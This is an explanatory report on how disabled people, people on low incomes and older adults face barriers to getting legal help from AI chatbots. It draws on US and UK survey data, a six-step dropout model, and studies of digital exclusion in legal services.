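# Barriers to AI legal help for disabled people, people on low incomes and older adults

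## How people get legal help from AI, and where they can be left out

Legal AI is any generative AI tool that people use to get legal information, advice or documents, whether a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or a product made for law. People use it for common civil law problems such as rent, debts, benefits, dismissal and divorce. Courts, charities and companies have begun to offer legal AI tools, often with the stated aim of helping people who cannot afford a lawyer. Many of these people are disabled, on low incomes or older, and these groups also tend to have more trouble with online services in general.

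### The shortage that AI is supposed to ease

Americans who cannot afford a lawyer get one at public expense if they face a criminal charge, but generally have no such right if they face eviction. Legal aid, which is free or subsidised help for people who cannot pay, covers some of the need. Its largest American funder is the Legal Services Corporation, which Congress set up in 1974. The corporation's report *The Justice Gap* (2022) found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that had affected them substantially in the past year. It defines low-income households as those at or below 125% of the federal poverty level, which include about 50 million people. For the report, the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,003 adults from such households in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and 3,305 better-off adults for comparison.

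Writers on AI and access to justice often quote the 92% figure, usually without explaining how it is calculated. *Seeking and Receiving Legal Help*, a chapter of the same Legal Services Corporation study, explains that the figure adds the problems for which people never sought legal help (75%) to those for which they sought it but got less than they needed (66% of the remaining 25%, or about 17%). So people never sought legal help for roughly four fifths of the problems in the 92%. A problem that a tenant resolved by persuading the landlord, without a lawyer, would count too. This probably helps to explain why even people with incomes of at least four times the poverty level went without enough legal help for 78% of their substantial problems.

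People's reasons for not seeking legal help matter for what AI might do. Among those who had left at least one problem without legal help, 46% mentioned cost. Not knowing what lawyers can do was at least as common. Respondents thought that a lawyer could not help with 44% of their problems, and were unsure about another 30%. People who do ask often get no help. Low-income people bring an estimated 1.9 million eligible problems a year to organisations that the corporation funds, and these organisations turn away about half for lack of resources.

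Some writers also cite the 92% figure as proof that things are getting worse. Hagan and Groff (2024) write in *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap* that it rose from 86% in five years. The Legal Services Corporation cautions against this comparison in *The Study*, its account of the method. The 2017 survey used a different list of problems and counted those of any severity, while the 92% covers only substantial ones.

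The usual figure for unmet legal need in England and Wales, 32%, has been misreported. It comes from a 2023 survey of 34 kinds of legal issue, commissioned by the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers there. In *Legal Services Board's response to call for evidence on value for money*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Orpin (2024) corrected an earlier figure of 36% and reported that 32% of people with a contentious legal issue, meaning one that involves a dispute, had an unmet legal need. That total is made up of about 20% who got no expert help, 9.8% whose issue took too long to resolve, and 2.6% who thought the help they got was inadequate. When the Legal Services Board (2026) announced its research on AI, it described the whole 32% as people who "receive no professional support", but in its own survey that group was about 20%.

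The American and English figures measure different things, so they do not show that one country is three times worse. The American figure is a share of problems among poor people, while the English one is a share of people at every income. In the United States, the Legal Services Corporation puts the gap at 91% both for low-income households that include a disabled person or a carer and for low-income people aged 65 and over. Neither group differs from poor people in general on this measure, but a figure already above 90% leaves little room for a difference to show. In England and Wales, Orpin reported unmet need among 42% of people whose disability limits their daily activities a lot, compared with 30% of people without such limits. The Legal Services Board also found more unmet need in households with incomes under £32,000. Its *Online survey of individuals’ handling of legal issues in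 England and Wales* rests on 17,668 online responses and only 500 offline ones, so it had few chances to reach people who do not use the internet. This limits what it can show about digital exclusion, which means being unable to use online services fully for lack of access, money, skill or trust.

### The tools

Three kinds of legal AI matter for people without lawyers. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, are not made for law but will answer legal questions, often free of charge. Consumer legal tools are products made for law that the public uses directly, with no lawyer in between: a service that drafts a letter to a landlord, say. Courts and legal aid bodies run assistants of their own, which usually cover one place or one subject and draw on material that the organisation has chosen. (Some legal aid bodies keep the AI behind the counter, where staff use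 it and a person still talks to the client.)

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Credible, Not Always Correct* that, in practice, many people without lawyers get their legal information from general-purpose chatbots, because more specialised systems remain largely restricted to professionals. Who runs a tool decides what it costs and whether users can turn to a person for help. A court or legal aid office can offer signposting (directing the user to a suitable person or service) and an offline route (the same service by phone, post or face to face). The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* points out that people who use an AI tool directly may have neither the professional oversight nor the complaints process that come with using a solicitor.

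All of these tools rest on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment, then trained further on examples and ratings of good replies. To answer a question, the model uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This process does not include looking up statutes. Many chatbots therefore search the web or a set of documents first and give the model the passages they find. This ties the answer to a source, but the model can still use the wrong passage or misinterpret the right one. The answer also depends heavily on how the user words the question, and a false answer reads as fluently as a true one. A hallucination is a confident AI statement that is made up, such as a law or an organisation that does not exist.

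### Six steps, and one tenant

To benefit from legal AI, a person has to reach the tool, operate it, describe the problem, receive a correct answer, judge that answer and act on it. People can drop out at any of these steps. Marian, an invented example, is 76, retired, and rents a flat in an American city. She has low vision and a prepaid phone. One morning she finds a notice on her door telling her to pay her overdue rent or leave. Housing cases like hers are common. Housing made up 35.7% of the cases that federally funded legal aid closed in 2025, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *New LSC report shows rise in cases involving domestic violence*.

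To get legal help from an AI tool, people must first know that it exists, have data left on their phone and, for some services, open an account, perhaps with a code sent by text message. Survey data from New Zealand suggest that some of these steps are harder for older and disabled people. *Half of disabled adults experienced a legal issue in 2023*, published by Whaikaha, the country's Ministry of Disabled People, reports that 82% of people aged 75 and over and 87% of disabled adults could easily get online most of the time, compared with 96% of the general population. Two-step verification, which requires an extra code at login, was a bigger obstacle. Among people aged 75 and over, 37% had not set it up and thought they could not easily do so, compared with 22% of disabled adults and 10% of the general population.

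Marian then has to operate it, either with the text enlarged until a few words fill the display or with a screen reader, software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. If the developer left the "send" button without a label, she hears only "button". If the software does not announce new text, she cannot tell that an answer has arrived. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the technical standard for making web pages usable by disabled people, cover these kinds of faults.

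A tenant who manages to reach a chatbot may type that her landlord wants her out and ask what to do. She may leave out her state, the date on the notice and the fact that her building is subsidised, because nobody has told her that these details matter. A lawyer would ask for them, but a chatbot may not. Many people stop before this point because they do not see their problem as a legal one.

A tenant who asks AI about eviction may get an answer that is wrong for her address. Eviction rules in the United States vary by state and locality, so an answer that is right for one city can give a tenant in the next the wrong deadline. The Pennsylvania Legal Aid Network's *New LSC eviction report reveals how local laws shape who stays housed* reports that Congress was concerned enough about this variation to order a study from the Legal Services Corporation. Owens and colleagues add that, in earlier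 research, language models did markedly better on prominent, often-cited courts than on obscure ones, and local housing courts are among the most obscure.

Marian must now judge what she has read, with little to help her. Owens and colleagues collected 153 accounts that people had posted on the discussion site Reddit about using AI for real legal problems. A minority mentioned checking the advice, for instance by asking several models or other Reddit users. The others may have checked without saying so, and Reddit users aren't typical of retired tenants. But people who write about a legal problem on Reddit are, if anything, likely to be more at ease online than Marian.

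Last, she has to act, which may mean filing a written reply, printing a form, getting to a courthouse, or speaking at a hearing as a self-represented litigant (someone in a court case without a lawyer). Advice alone will not do all of this for her. The Legal Services Corporation found that when low-income Americans did talk to a lawyer, they wanted advice on their situation for 59% of the problems and representation in court for 39%.

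The harm depends on when someone drops out. If Marian never reaches the tool, cannot use it or gives up trying to describe her problem, she has lost little more than time. But if she acts on a wrong answer, she may miss a deadline that she would have met by phoning the court.

### What the odds look like

Suppose that 90% of people pass each step, and that passing one step has no bearing on passing the next. The share who pass all six is then 0.9 multiplied by itself six times:

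0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

About 53% get through all six steps, although no single step looks bad. For 90% to get through, each step would need a pass rate of about 98.3%. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a survey. Real steps are also less tidy, because people go back and rephrase, and a daughter or a neighbour may do the typing.

The assumption that the steps are independent is the least realistic part, because the same people tend to face several barriers. Whaikaha notes that disability becomes more common with age, so disabled people and older adults, the two groups with the poorest internet access, overlap. The Legal Services Corporation counts 10.7 million disabled Americans with household incomes below 125% of the poverty threshold. Low-income households that include a disabled person or a carer are also more likely to have many legal problems: 48% had five or more in a year, compared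 with 39% of all low-income households. Jarvis, writing for the New Hampshire Bar Association about that state's 2025 Legal Needs Study, lists transport, limited internet access, disability, age and geography together.

In one of the corporation's client stories, Nancy (not her real name), an elderly disabled woman in New Jersey, lost her identity documents, could not access her bank account without them and fell behind on her rent. She asked legal aid for help, but the office lost contact with her when the pandemic began. A staff member eventually found her after she had spent months isolated and living on donated food, and the office got her a new identity card.

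When failures cluster in the same people, a larger share of people get through overall. In the extreme case, where the same 10% of people fail at every step, 90% pass all six. In a milder and more plausible case, a fifth of the population has a 60% chance at each step and everybody else has a 97.5% chance, so the average at each step is still 90%. About 86% of the better-placed four fifths get through all six steps, compared with just under 5% (0.6⁶) of the remaining fifth. Overall, about 70% succeed, well above the 53% expected if failures were independent, so a developer who looked only at the total could miss how few people in the worse-placed fifth get through.

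Fixing one step also does little for the disadvantaged fifth. If a redesign let all of them use the tool without trouble, their chance of getting through would rise from about 5% to about 8%, because five other steps remain. A helper who stays with someone from the notice to the hearing can improve their chances at several steps, which is roughly what Nancy's legal aid office did.

### Two expectations

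Some legal experts and regulators hope AI will bring legal help to people who had none. Hagan, who directs Stanford's Legal Design Lab, and Groff, a partner at the law firm K&L Gates, see AI as a chance to address the American crisis in access to legal help in a way that was not possible before. Orpin, the Legal Services Board's chief executive, said in 2026 that for many people who cannot afford advice the tools "could be genuinely transformative". In the board's survey of 1,000 adults in England and Wales, 70% expected AI to make legal services easier to use and 64% expected it to make them more affordable, though these figures reflect expectations rather than experience.

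There are good reasons to hope that AI can narrow the gap in legal help. Most of the American gap consists of problems that people never took to a lawyer, mainly because of cost or because they did not know a lawyer could help. A free chatbot removes the fee, and people can describe a problem to it without knowing that the problem is legal. Glesner Fines (2025), in *AI, UPL, & A2J*, an article on AI and legal services for low-income people, adds that access to justice need not mean access to courts and lawyers, and that for some people, handling a legal problem themselves is the only realistic option. For them, the fair comparison is between AI and no help at all. The Legal Services Board's *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026), a review prepared for the board by the consultancy o-x.ai, accepts that this makes it harder to weigh the risks and benefits.

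Sceptics expect AI to help mainly people who can already help themselves. Owens and colleagues argue that a lawyer who gives advice is also responsible for its soundness, whereas a chatbot leaves that responsibility to the user, and so to the people "least equipped to bear it". They draw on the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur, who holds that the problem with civil justice is exclusion and inequality, not simply a shortage of legal services. On that view, more advice can leave the inequality unchanged or make it worse. The 78% figure for better-off Americans gives the sceptics some support, because it shows that better-off people also have many problems they never take to a lawyer. They can use the same chatbots, and they are more likely to have a good internet connection and a friend who can check the answer.

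The two expectations can both be true, because one compares a poor tenant with the same tenant before AI, and the other compares her with her better-off neighbour. Both come true in the invented population above, where nearly 5% of the disadvantaged fifth and 86% of everyone else get help they would otherwise have lacked. The hopeful expectation fails outright only if wrong answers do more harm than right answers do good. How unequal the gains are depends on the real pass rates and on how often the same people fail at several steps.

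## Who takes legal problems to a chatbot: the JUSTICE survey in the UK

JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group on administrative justice, asked people what they had already done with legal AI, whereas the Legal Services Board asked what people expect of it. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes the survey as the first large-scale study of how the public uses chatbots for legal help. The survey is mainly relevant to the first of the six steps, reaching the tool.

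The researchers recruited 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026 through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. They used quotas to match the sample to the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3%) had used an AI chatbot for help, information or advice about it. Chance alone could move that percentage by about two points either way.

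Among people with a recent dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. The share of people who reported a dispute was much the same in every age band. Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to be male and to be employed, but JUSTICE published no figures for either difference. Neither JUSTICE's press release, *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), nor its longer account has a breakdown by disability or income.

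### What people asked, and where else they went

The researchers also invited the 233 chatbot users to share their conversations, and 77 did. Consumer disputes, housing and employment came up often, alongside debt collection, family law, medical negligence and insurance. Legal aid in the UK covers few of these problems.

People most often asked directly about their rights and options. Many wanted help improving a letter they had drafted or writing one from scratch. One person, chased by a bailiff for council tax on a home they had left months earlier, asked for a script to use on the phone. Another pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked the chatbot to put it in "normal person language". Some people were frightened of going to court and wanted reassurance. JUSTICE considers this risky because other research suggests that chatbots trained to be warm make more mistakes and reinforce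 false beliefs more often. The researchers have not yet assessed the quality of the replies.

Some participants used a chatbot to check on their lawyer. One was unimpressed to learn that a solicitor handling a property purchase had checked a building's height on Google Maps. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports research by the Legal Ombudsman, which deals with complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, showing that AI more often discourages unhappy clients from complaining than encourages them to. This saves some people from making hopeless complaints but may also deter people whose complaints are valid.

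Only 6% of the chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on AI alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, such as family, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. Even if the 3.7 includes the chatbot, they used more other sources than non-users did.

Chatbot users were less likely than non-users to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% compared with 44.6%, a statistically significant difference), but somewhat more likely to have gone to a legal helpline or to Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice. AI may be replacing solicitors for some people. It is just as possible that people who can't afford a solicitor try everything else, including chatbots, or that younger people have the kind of dispute, such as a faulty phone or a withheld deposit, for which few people of any age would hire a solicitor. JUSTICE published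 no comparison that controls for age or type of problem, so it isn't possible to tell from its figures which explanation is right.

### Is the justice gap widening?

JUSTICE concludes that women, older people and unemployed people with unmet legal needs "are not benefiting equally", because chatbot users are younger, more often male and more often employed, and already have the digital means to find other help. It suggests that the justice gap may be widening for these groups.

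Including people without internet access, who cannot join Prolific, would widen the age difference in the sample and so strengthen this argument. Good Things Foundation's *Digital Nation 2026* (2026) counts 2.2 million people in the UK as offline, and they presumably take few legal problems to chatbots. Most of them are probably old, since 83% of adults without home internet are 65 or over, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026).

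People who join Prolific also use AI unusually often. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults there in December 2025, and 68% used a chatbot at least once a week. The closest official survey is by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), which wrote to randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026 and received 30,698 responses, on paper or online. Its results imply that about 44% of adults use generative AI weekly. If Prolific inflates legal use to the same degree, the share of people with a dispute who took it to a chatbot would be nearer 11% than 16%.

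Other national surveys also show a steep fall with age, although they measure different things. Of these, *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) covers the widest range of everyday problems. It reports a July 2026 poll of 3,014 people for AdviceUK, a network of free advice services.

| Survey | What people had done | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUSTICE | Used a chatbot for a legal dispute in the past two years (people with a dispute only) | 26% (18 to 24) | 10% (55 to 64) |
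| AdviceUK | Used AI for advice or information on a problem such as money, benefits, housing or law | 52% (18 to 24) | 11% (65 and over) |
| DSIT | Used generative AI for any purpose in the past three months | 75% or more (under 45) | 18% (75 to 84), 8% (85 and over) |

AdviceUK also found more use among people earning £40,000 or more than among those earning less (41% against 30%). The difference by education was larger still in DSIT's survey, where 75% of people with a degree had used generative AI in the past three months, compared with 19% of people with no qualifications. Among generative AI users who answered DSIT's survey online, 16% had used it for legal or financial issues in the past three months, equivalent to roughly 9% of all adults. This figure is easy to confuse with JUSTICE's 16%.

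JUSTICE has good evidence that older people use chatbots less, but it is much less certain that they lose out as a result. Suppose a chatbot leaves the average user better off by the same amount, *b*, at every age. Use then adds 0.26*b* to the average position of the youngest group with disputes and 0.10*b* to that of people aged 55 to 64, which shifts the difference between them by 0.16*b* in favour of the young. If 60 users in 100 get help they would otherwise have lacked and 20 end up worse off, *b* is 0.4 and the shift is 6.4 percentage points. There is no shift if wrong answers hurt as many people as right answers help, and if they hurt more, older people are better off for using chatbots less.

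Nobody has measured *b* in the UK. *AI and justice* (2026), a Nuffield Foundation review of the evidence, found no study of how people are affected when an AI-assisted process sorts, advises on or decides their case in a UK justice setting. JUSTICE plans follow-up interviews to find out whether people act on what chatbots tell them and how their disputes end.

Chatbots can widen a gap in legal help only if the people who gain least from them were already behind. JUSTICE published nothing on unmet need by age or gender. If young people with disputes were the ones without help, their heavier use of chatbots could narrow the gap.

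The claim about unemployed people is the weakest of the three. JUSTICE reports that chatbot users were more likely to be employed, but most people without jobs in a survey are not looking for work. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 18.8% were retired or not in paid work for reasons such as long-term sickness, and only 3.9% were looking for a job. If JUSTICE's sample was similar, about 56 of its 1,428 people with disputes were unemployed, and perhaps nine of those had used a chatbot. The employment difference may largely reflect the age difference, since retired people are older.

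Some people choose not to use AI. Among online respondents to DSIT's survey who had not used generative AI, 44% preferred to do things without it and 32% felt they did not know enough about it. Not knowing enough sounds like digital exclusion, but preferring to do without AI much less so. Women may also be more cautious than men about chatbots. In Enock and Margetts's survey, men were less worried about the risks, even after the researchers allowed for how often people used chatbots.

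Counting only chatbot use may also overstate the age difference in AI use. Enock and Margetts point out that people who never open a chatbot still see AI-written summaries in search engines. A 70-year-old who searches for "notice to leave flat" may read an answer written by generative AI without thinking of it as AI, and would probably tell a researcher she had not used a chatbot.

Chatbots could also hurt people who never use them, if AI-drafted paperwork makes everyone wait longer for advice services and the courts. JUSTICE notes reports that advice services are struggling with a growing number of AI-generated documents. It also notes that claims in the county courts of England and Wales rose by 30% between the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the last quarter of 2025. It says it cannot show that AI caused the rise, which began from a low point after the pandemic.

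### Disabled people in the figures

Official figures on disability do not cover AI use. DSIT found that 59% of disabled adults could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82% of other adults, but its report breaks down AI use only by age, qualification and region. Disabled people are older on average, so some of the difference in skills probably reflects age. *Disabled people urge role in AI design to improve access* (Tarre, 2026) reports a poll that asked 1,032 disabled adults in the UK what would make AI more accessible. The most common answer, from 40%, was to involve disabled people in designing and testing it. This is useful to developers but does not show how many disabled people use AI now.

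American data are better on what disabled people do with AI. *The AI Quagmire* (2026), a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, found that 44% of disabled participants had used AI to describe images or surroundings, compared with 26% of non-disabled participants. Among people who used AI for notes and writing, it found that disability generally made no difference to how often they did so. For a blind tenant with a paper notice on the door, the most useful thing a chatbot can do may be to read the notice aloud, before any legal question comes up.

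AFB surveyed only disabled people who already used AI at least occasionally, so these results cannot show how many disabled people AI leaves out, including those who gave up when trying to log in. To make the survey accessible, the foundation offered it in plain language and by phone or American Sign Language as well as online. Its findings suggest that disabled people who use AI find many uses for it.

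### Low use and higher trust

Age may matter differently once a person has an answer. Enock and Margetts asked people how much they trust different sources on six topics, including legal matters. Overall, 69% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on legal matters, including 18.7% who trusted them very much. People trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more.

Enock and Margetts found that older people were slightly more likely to trust chatbots on the law. Each extra ten years of age multiplied the odds of trust (the number of people who trust chatbots divided by the number who don't) by 1.13, holding constant gender, education, political views and whether people used chatbots at least weekly. Using chatbots at least weekly multiplied the odds by 4.54.

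An example shows how the two effects combine. Say that a 25-year-old who uses chatbots every week has a 75% chance of trusting them on the law, which is odds of 3. A 70-year-old who uses them just as often is four and a half decades older, so the odds are

3 × 1.13^4.5 ≈ 5.2,

which is a chance of about 84%. For a 70-year-old who uses chatbots less than weekly, the odds fall to 5.2 ÷ 4.54 ≈ 1.15, a chance of about 53%. Older people therefore trust chatbots more than younger people who use them equally often. Since most older people use them less, the typical 70-year-old may well trust them less than the typical 25-year-old.

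The age effect is also uncertain. Each participant rated only two of the six topics, so the estimate for legal matters is based on 638 people, and the plausible range for the multiplier runs from 1.00, which means no effect, to 1.28. Enock and Margetts tested age on all six topics, and none of the age effects would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The estimates do have the same direction on every topic except personal relationships. Older people on Prolific are likely to be more at ease online than most people their age, and their trust may not be typical either.

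If the effect is real, it would matter most at the fifth step, judging the answer. Marian, the invented tenant, might open a chatbot for the first time on the morning she finds the notice. She would not have seen a chatbot make mistakes, and she may not know that rephrasing a question can expose a shaky answer. In DSIT's survey, only 19% of generative AI users aged 75 to 84 felt able to use common AI tools efficiently, compared with 79% of users aged 16 to 19. If Marian also believes what she reads, she may act on a wrong deadline that a more experienced user would have questioned.

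Older people may not be the group most at risk, for two reasons. First, Enock and Margetts found that regular users trust chatbots more than occasional users do, so experience does not seem to make people more cautious, although people who already trust chatbots may also be more likely to become regular users. Second, younger people appear more willing to act on AI alone. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people by the price comparison site Uswitch, in which 18% of all respondents and 40% of Generation Z had made a personal decision based solely on a chatbot's advice. Younger people use AI more, but that probably does not explain the whole difference. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (Ofcom, 2026), which draws on a survey of 7,533 adults by the UK communications regulator, found that 79% of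 people aged 16 to 24 use AI tools, compared with 54% of all adults, a much smaller ratio than 40% to 18%. However, Uswitch asked about personal decisions of every kind, few of which have consequences as serious as an eviction.

A survey question about trust also cannot measure how well people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, which is the skill that matters. Someone who believes every answer will accept the wrong ones too, while someone who believes none will reject good advice.

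In autumn 2023, students at Stanford Law School (2024) interviewed 43 American adults, about half over Zoom and half in the lobby of a family courthouse in California. They gave each person an imaginary eviction notice and a choice of ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing Chat. After people used the tool, their average trust in it rose from 2.3 to 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some who said they distrusted it still accepted specific facts without question, such as the number of days a local rule allowed. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so these scores are out of date, but the interviews show why answers to a survey question about trust may not reflect how people use a deadline that a chatbot gives them. The people recruited at the courthouse were also more often beginners with AI than those recruited online, which is another reason to be careful with Prolific samples.

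People may judge an answer better when they have someone to ask. AdviceUK asked respondents which they would follow if an AI tool contradicted a free, independent advice service, and 47% chose the advice service and 12% the AI tool. But an adviser can only help people who are able to reach one. Among people who had looked for such advice, 31% had at least one problem for which they got no help, waited over a month or had yet to hear back, and 20% had found services that were available only online.

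## A study of 454 digitally excluded users of legal services

JUSTICE recruited through a website, so its survey could not include people who are offline. M.E.L Research, a British consultancy, reached some of them by phone and by knocking on doors. It did the work for four regulators of legal professionals in England and Wales: the Bar Standards Board, CILEx Regulation, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, and the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), which oversees accountants who do probate work. *Digital Exclusion Research* (Higginson, 2025) describes the results. The study is about portals, online forms and email, and chatbots come up only in passing, so applying its findings to legal AI requires inference.

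### Who counted as excluded

The researchers first interviewed nine organisations, including JUSTICE, the charity Age UK and the Law Centres Network. They then defined digital exclusion by four overlapping dimensions: access (a reliable connection and a device), affordability (the cost of data, equipment and repairs), ability (skills and confidence) and attitude (trust, motivation and willingness to share sensitive information online). A problem with one can quickly cause others. One organisation described a client who broke her phone, lost access to online banking, and ended up facing legal action and losing her job.

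Good Things Foundation's *The new digital divide* uses a similar model, but it groups data and devices under access and adds "architecture", meaning inclusive and accessible design. This addition matters for legal AI because M.E.L's four dimensions mostly describe the user, and a "send" button that a screen reader cannot name would be a fault in the product.

The survey was open to people who had used or tried to use a legal service in the past five years and who met at least one of four criteria: no internet at home, going online once a week or less, low confidence with complicated online services, or relying on others at least sometimes to use online services. The researchers excluded anyone who used mobile banking or managed a government account online without help. They surveyed 300 people through an online panel, 130 by phone and 24 face to face. They then interviewed 30 participants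 in depth, all of whom had internet at home.

More people met the fourth criterion than any other, with 89% relying on others at least sometimes. It is easy to meet, and many of the 454 do not seem very excluded. Ninety per cent had internet at home and 62% went online every day. While 49% felt confident using complicated services such as healthcare or banking, 50% did not.

That 50% depends heavily on how the researchers found people. Among those who answered by phone or face to face, 92% lacked confidence. The share in the online panel must therefore have been about

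(0.50 × 454 − 0.92 × 154) ÷ 300 ≈ 0.28.

The headline figure would have been about 60% if the researchers had surveyed equal numbers of people online and offline. They did not weight the results to match any wider population, so the percentages do not measure how common each problem is among digitally excluded people in general.

The study also used "legal service" in a broad sense. Wills and probate was the most common type, with 35% of participants, followed by social security law with 33%. The questionnaire's examples of social security law were unemployment, disability and retirement benefits. Starting an application online could count as using a service, so some participants may have been describing a benefit claim that involved no lawyer.

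### Age, disability and income

Low confidence was much more common among people aged 55 and over (77%) and economically inactive people (76%). Women were somewhat less confident than the sample as a whole. Among people aged 55 and over, 23% had no internet at home, compared with 9% of all participants.

Higginson published no results by disability or income, and the profile of participants includes neither. Economic inactivity is a poor substitute for both, since it covers well-off retirees as well as people too ill to work. The organisations named poverty as the main cause of digital exclusion, and interviewees mentioned arthritis, limited mobility and pay-as-you-go data, but the survey cannot show how much these factors matter.

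Better evidence on these groups comes from outside legal services. Age UK's *Digital Done Right* (2026) uses the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, a nationally representative survey, to group people aged 65 and over in England by how they use the internet. About 15% are "digitally included", meaning they go online daily, use several devices, and manage their money and healthcare online. Another 47% are partially included, 25% are partially excluded, and 13% never go online. Older people who are disabled, in poor health or short of money are more likely to be in the last two groups. Among the partially excluded, 66% have help to go online some or all of the time.

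### What happened when the service went online

Providers asked 82% of participants to do some part of the legal process online. Of all participants, 20% managed this alone, 28% managed with help from friends or family, 24% managed with help from the provider, and 10% asked for a different method. Higginson writes that 20% of the people asked to go online managed alone, and the regulators repeat this as "one in five". But the four figures add up to 82%, so the 20% is a share of everyone surveyed. Among people asked to go online, the share who managed alone is slightly higher, at about 24%, and about three quarters needed help or another method.

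Some providers seem to have adjusted already to clients' lack of internet access. Only 17% of all participants were not asked to do anything online, compared with 59% of those without home internet. Higginson takes this as a sign that providers had discussed access at the start. The area of law may matter too, since wills and probate clients, who were often older, were the least likely to have to go online.

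Security was the most common problem people mentioned with the online part, at 49%. Of 366 people, 363 mentioned at least one problem, but the questionnaire had no option for people who had had none. CILEx Regulation's *New Digital Exclusion research report published* (2025) gives another widely quoted figure, that low confidence was a problem for 47% of people "when accessing legal services online". In Higginson's detailed results, the 47% comes from a different question, about what stops people using the internet more often, which the researchers asked only the 171 participants who went online less than daily.

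Of the 355 people who answered, 56% thought going online had made their case take longer, 15% thought it had made their case quicker, and 5%, about 18 people, could not resolve the matter because of it. Legal Futures' *Law firms need to keep “meaningful offline routes” to services* splits the 56% into 30% who thought their case took a little longer and 26% who thought it took a lot longer.

Several interviewees gave up, including a woman who abandoned a personal injury claim after struggling to get a phone call from a firm that communicated by email and online portal. Others sent documents and heard nothing, so they did not know whether the firm had received them.

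### Slower, but better?

The most puzzling result is that 71% of 333 people thought they had got a better legal outcome because they did things online (32% definitely and 39% probably). Only 21% thought not. Many of the satisfied people must also have found the process slow. Providers had asked 366 participants to go online. About 236 of them reported a better outcome and about 199 a longer wait, so at least

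236 + 199 − 366 = 69

reported both.

These findings are compatible, since a firm that makes a client upload every document may take longer and build a stronger case. Higginson's explanation is that online tools improve outcomes when they are well designed and come with support, and more than half of all participants had help with the online part. But Higginson does not break down outcomes by whether people had help, so the explanation remains a guess.

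A more mundane explanation is the wording of the question. People could answer "Yes, definitely", "Yes, probably" or "No, not at all", or say that it was too soon to tell or that the question did not apply. They could not report a worse outcome or give a mild "no". Participants would also have found it hard to judge, because most people go through a probate or a divorce once and can't compare it with the same case done on paper. One interviewee said of a solicitor, "I have no idea if I could have got something better."

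The 71% probably measures relief or satisfaction more than results. It suggests that most people who found online services hard did not regret using them, which weakens the study as a case against digital services. ICAEW states in its guidance for firms, *Supporting digitally excluded consumers in legal services*, that consumers with digital challenges "faced poorer outcomes". The survey cannot support that claim because everyone in it met the test for exclusion, so there was no comparison group to show whether they did worse than other clients. Confident internet users might also complain about slow portals and confusing jargon, and Higginson expects that many would.

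### When a relative does the typing

Over half the participants (56%), and 47% of those in the online panel, always or often relied on others to use online services. Relying on others was one way to qualify for the study, so these figures are a poor guide to the general population. An earlier Ofcom study, reported by ISPreview, found that 43% of people who don't go online at home had asked somebody to do something online for them.

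A son who uploads his mother's papers can read them, and if they include her will, he may also stand to inherit. "I didn't want my daughter knowing everything," one participant told the researchers, and others said much the same. The organisations described worse cases, in which carers or partners had taken over people's accounts. When someone is trying to leave an abusive partner, their usual helper may be that partner, who should not see what is on the screen.

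When someone relies on a helper to go online, the helper can end up making the decisions too. One woman's son did most of her case online, and she "wasn't sure what I was agreeing to sometimes". Another participant's son found the solicitor and made the booking, and the participant turned up when told. CILEx Regulation's *Digital by Default* (2026) calls such helpers "proxy users" and warns firms about the risks to privacy and consent. ICAEW tells firms to get the client's explicit consent before dealing with a helper.

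People who rely on helpers may also have to wait for them, because helpers have jobs and children, and a legal deadline can pass before they are free. One participant found out about a form so late that a neighbour had to help fill it in in a hurry. Suppose that Marian, the tenant with low vision, finds a notice on her door on a Monday that gives her five days, and that her daughter, who can use the website, visits on Sundays. The deadline will have passed before her daughter reads the notice.

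Of the 409 participants who had tried to get round their problems with online services, 86% rated their workaround effective. The most common workaround by far was help from friends or family (70%). A relative can also notice that a letter looks like a scam or that an answer makes no sense.

### What a chatbot would change

The researchers did not ask about AI. Chatbots appear in three remarks, two from organisations and one from a woman who had arranged a power of attorney and then probate. All three remarks expressed a preference for dealing with a person. The woman wanted to talk to somebody when she didn't understand: "Not a chatbot, not a forum, just a person." People may well have been thinking of the scripted assistants on bank websites, which are far less capable than the chatbots of 2026. The points about AI below are therefore inferred from the barriers that people described.

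A chatbot should help most with jargon. Interviewees couldn't follow letters and emails from their own lawyers, and one found it hard to search for a lawyer without knowing "the right words to use". People can describe a problem to a chatbot in ordinary words. They can also ask it to simplify a legal letter, as some people in the JUSTICE survey had done. A chatbot is available at any hour, which would suit the carer who said she was caring "all day and night" and the people who rang a firm and got only voicemail. It also spares people some embarrassment, since several participants would not admit to a solicitor that they were struggling, and they can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly without anyone watching.

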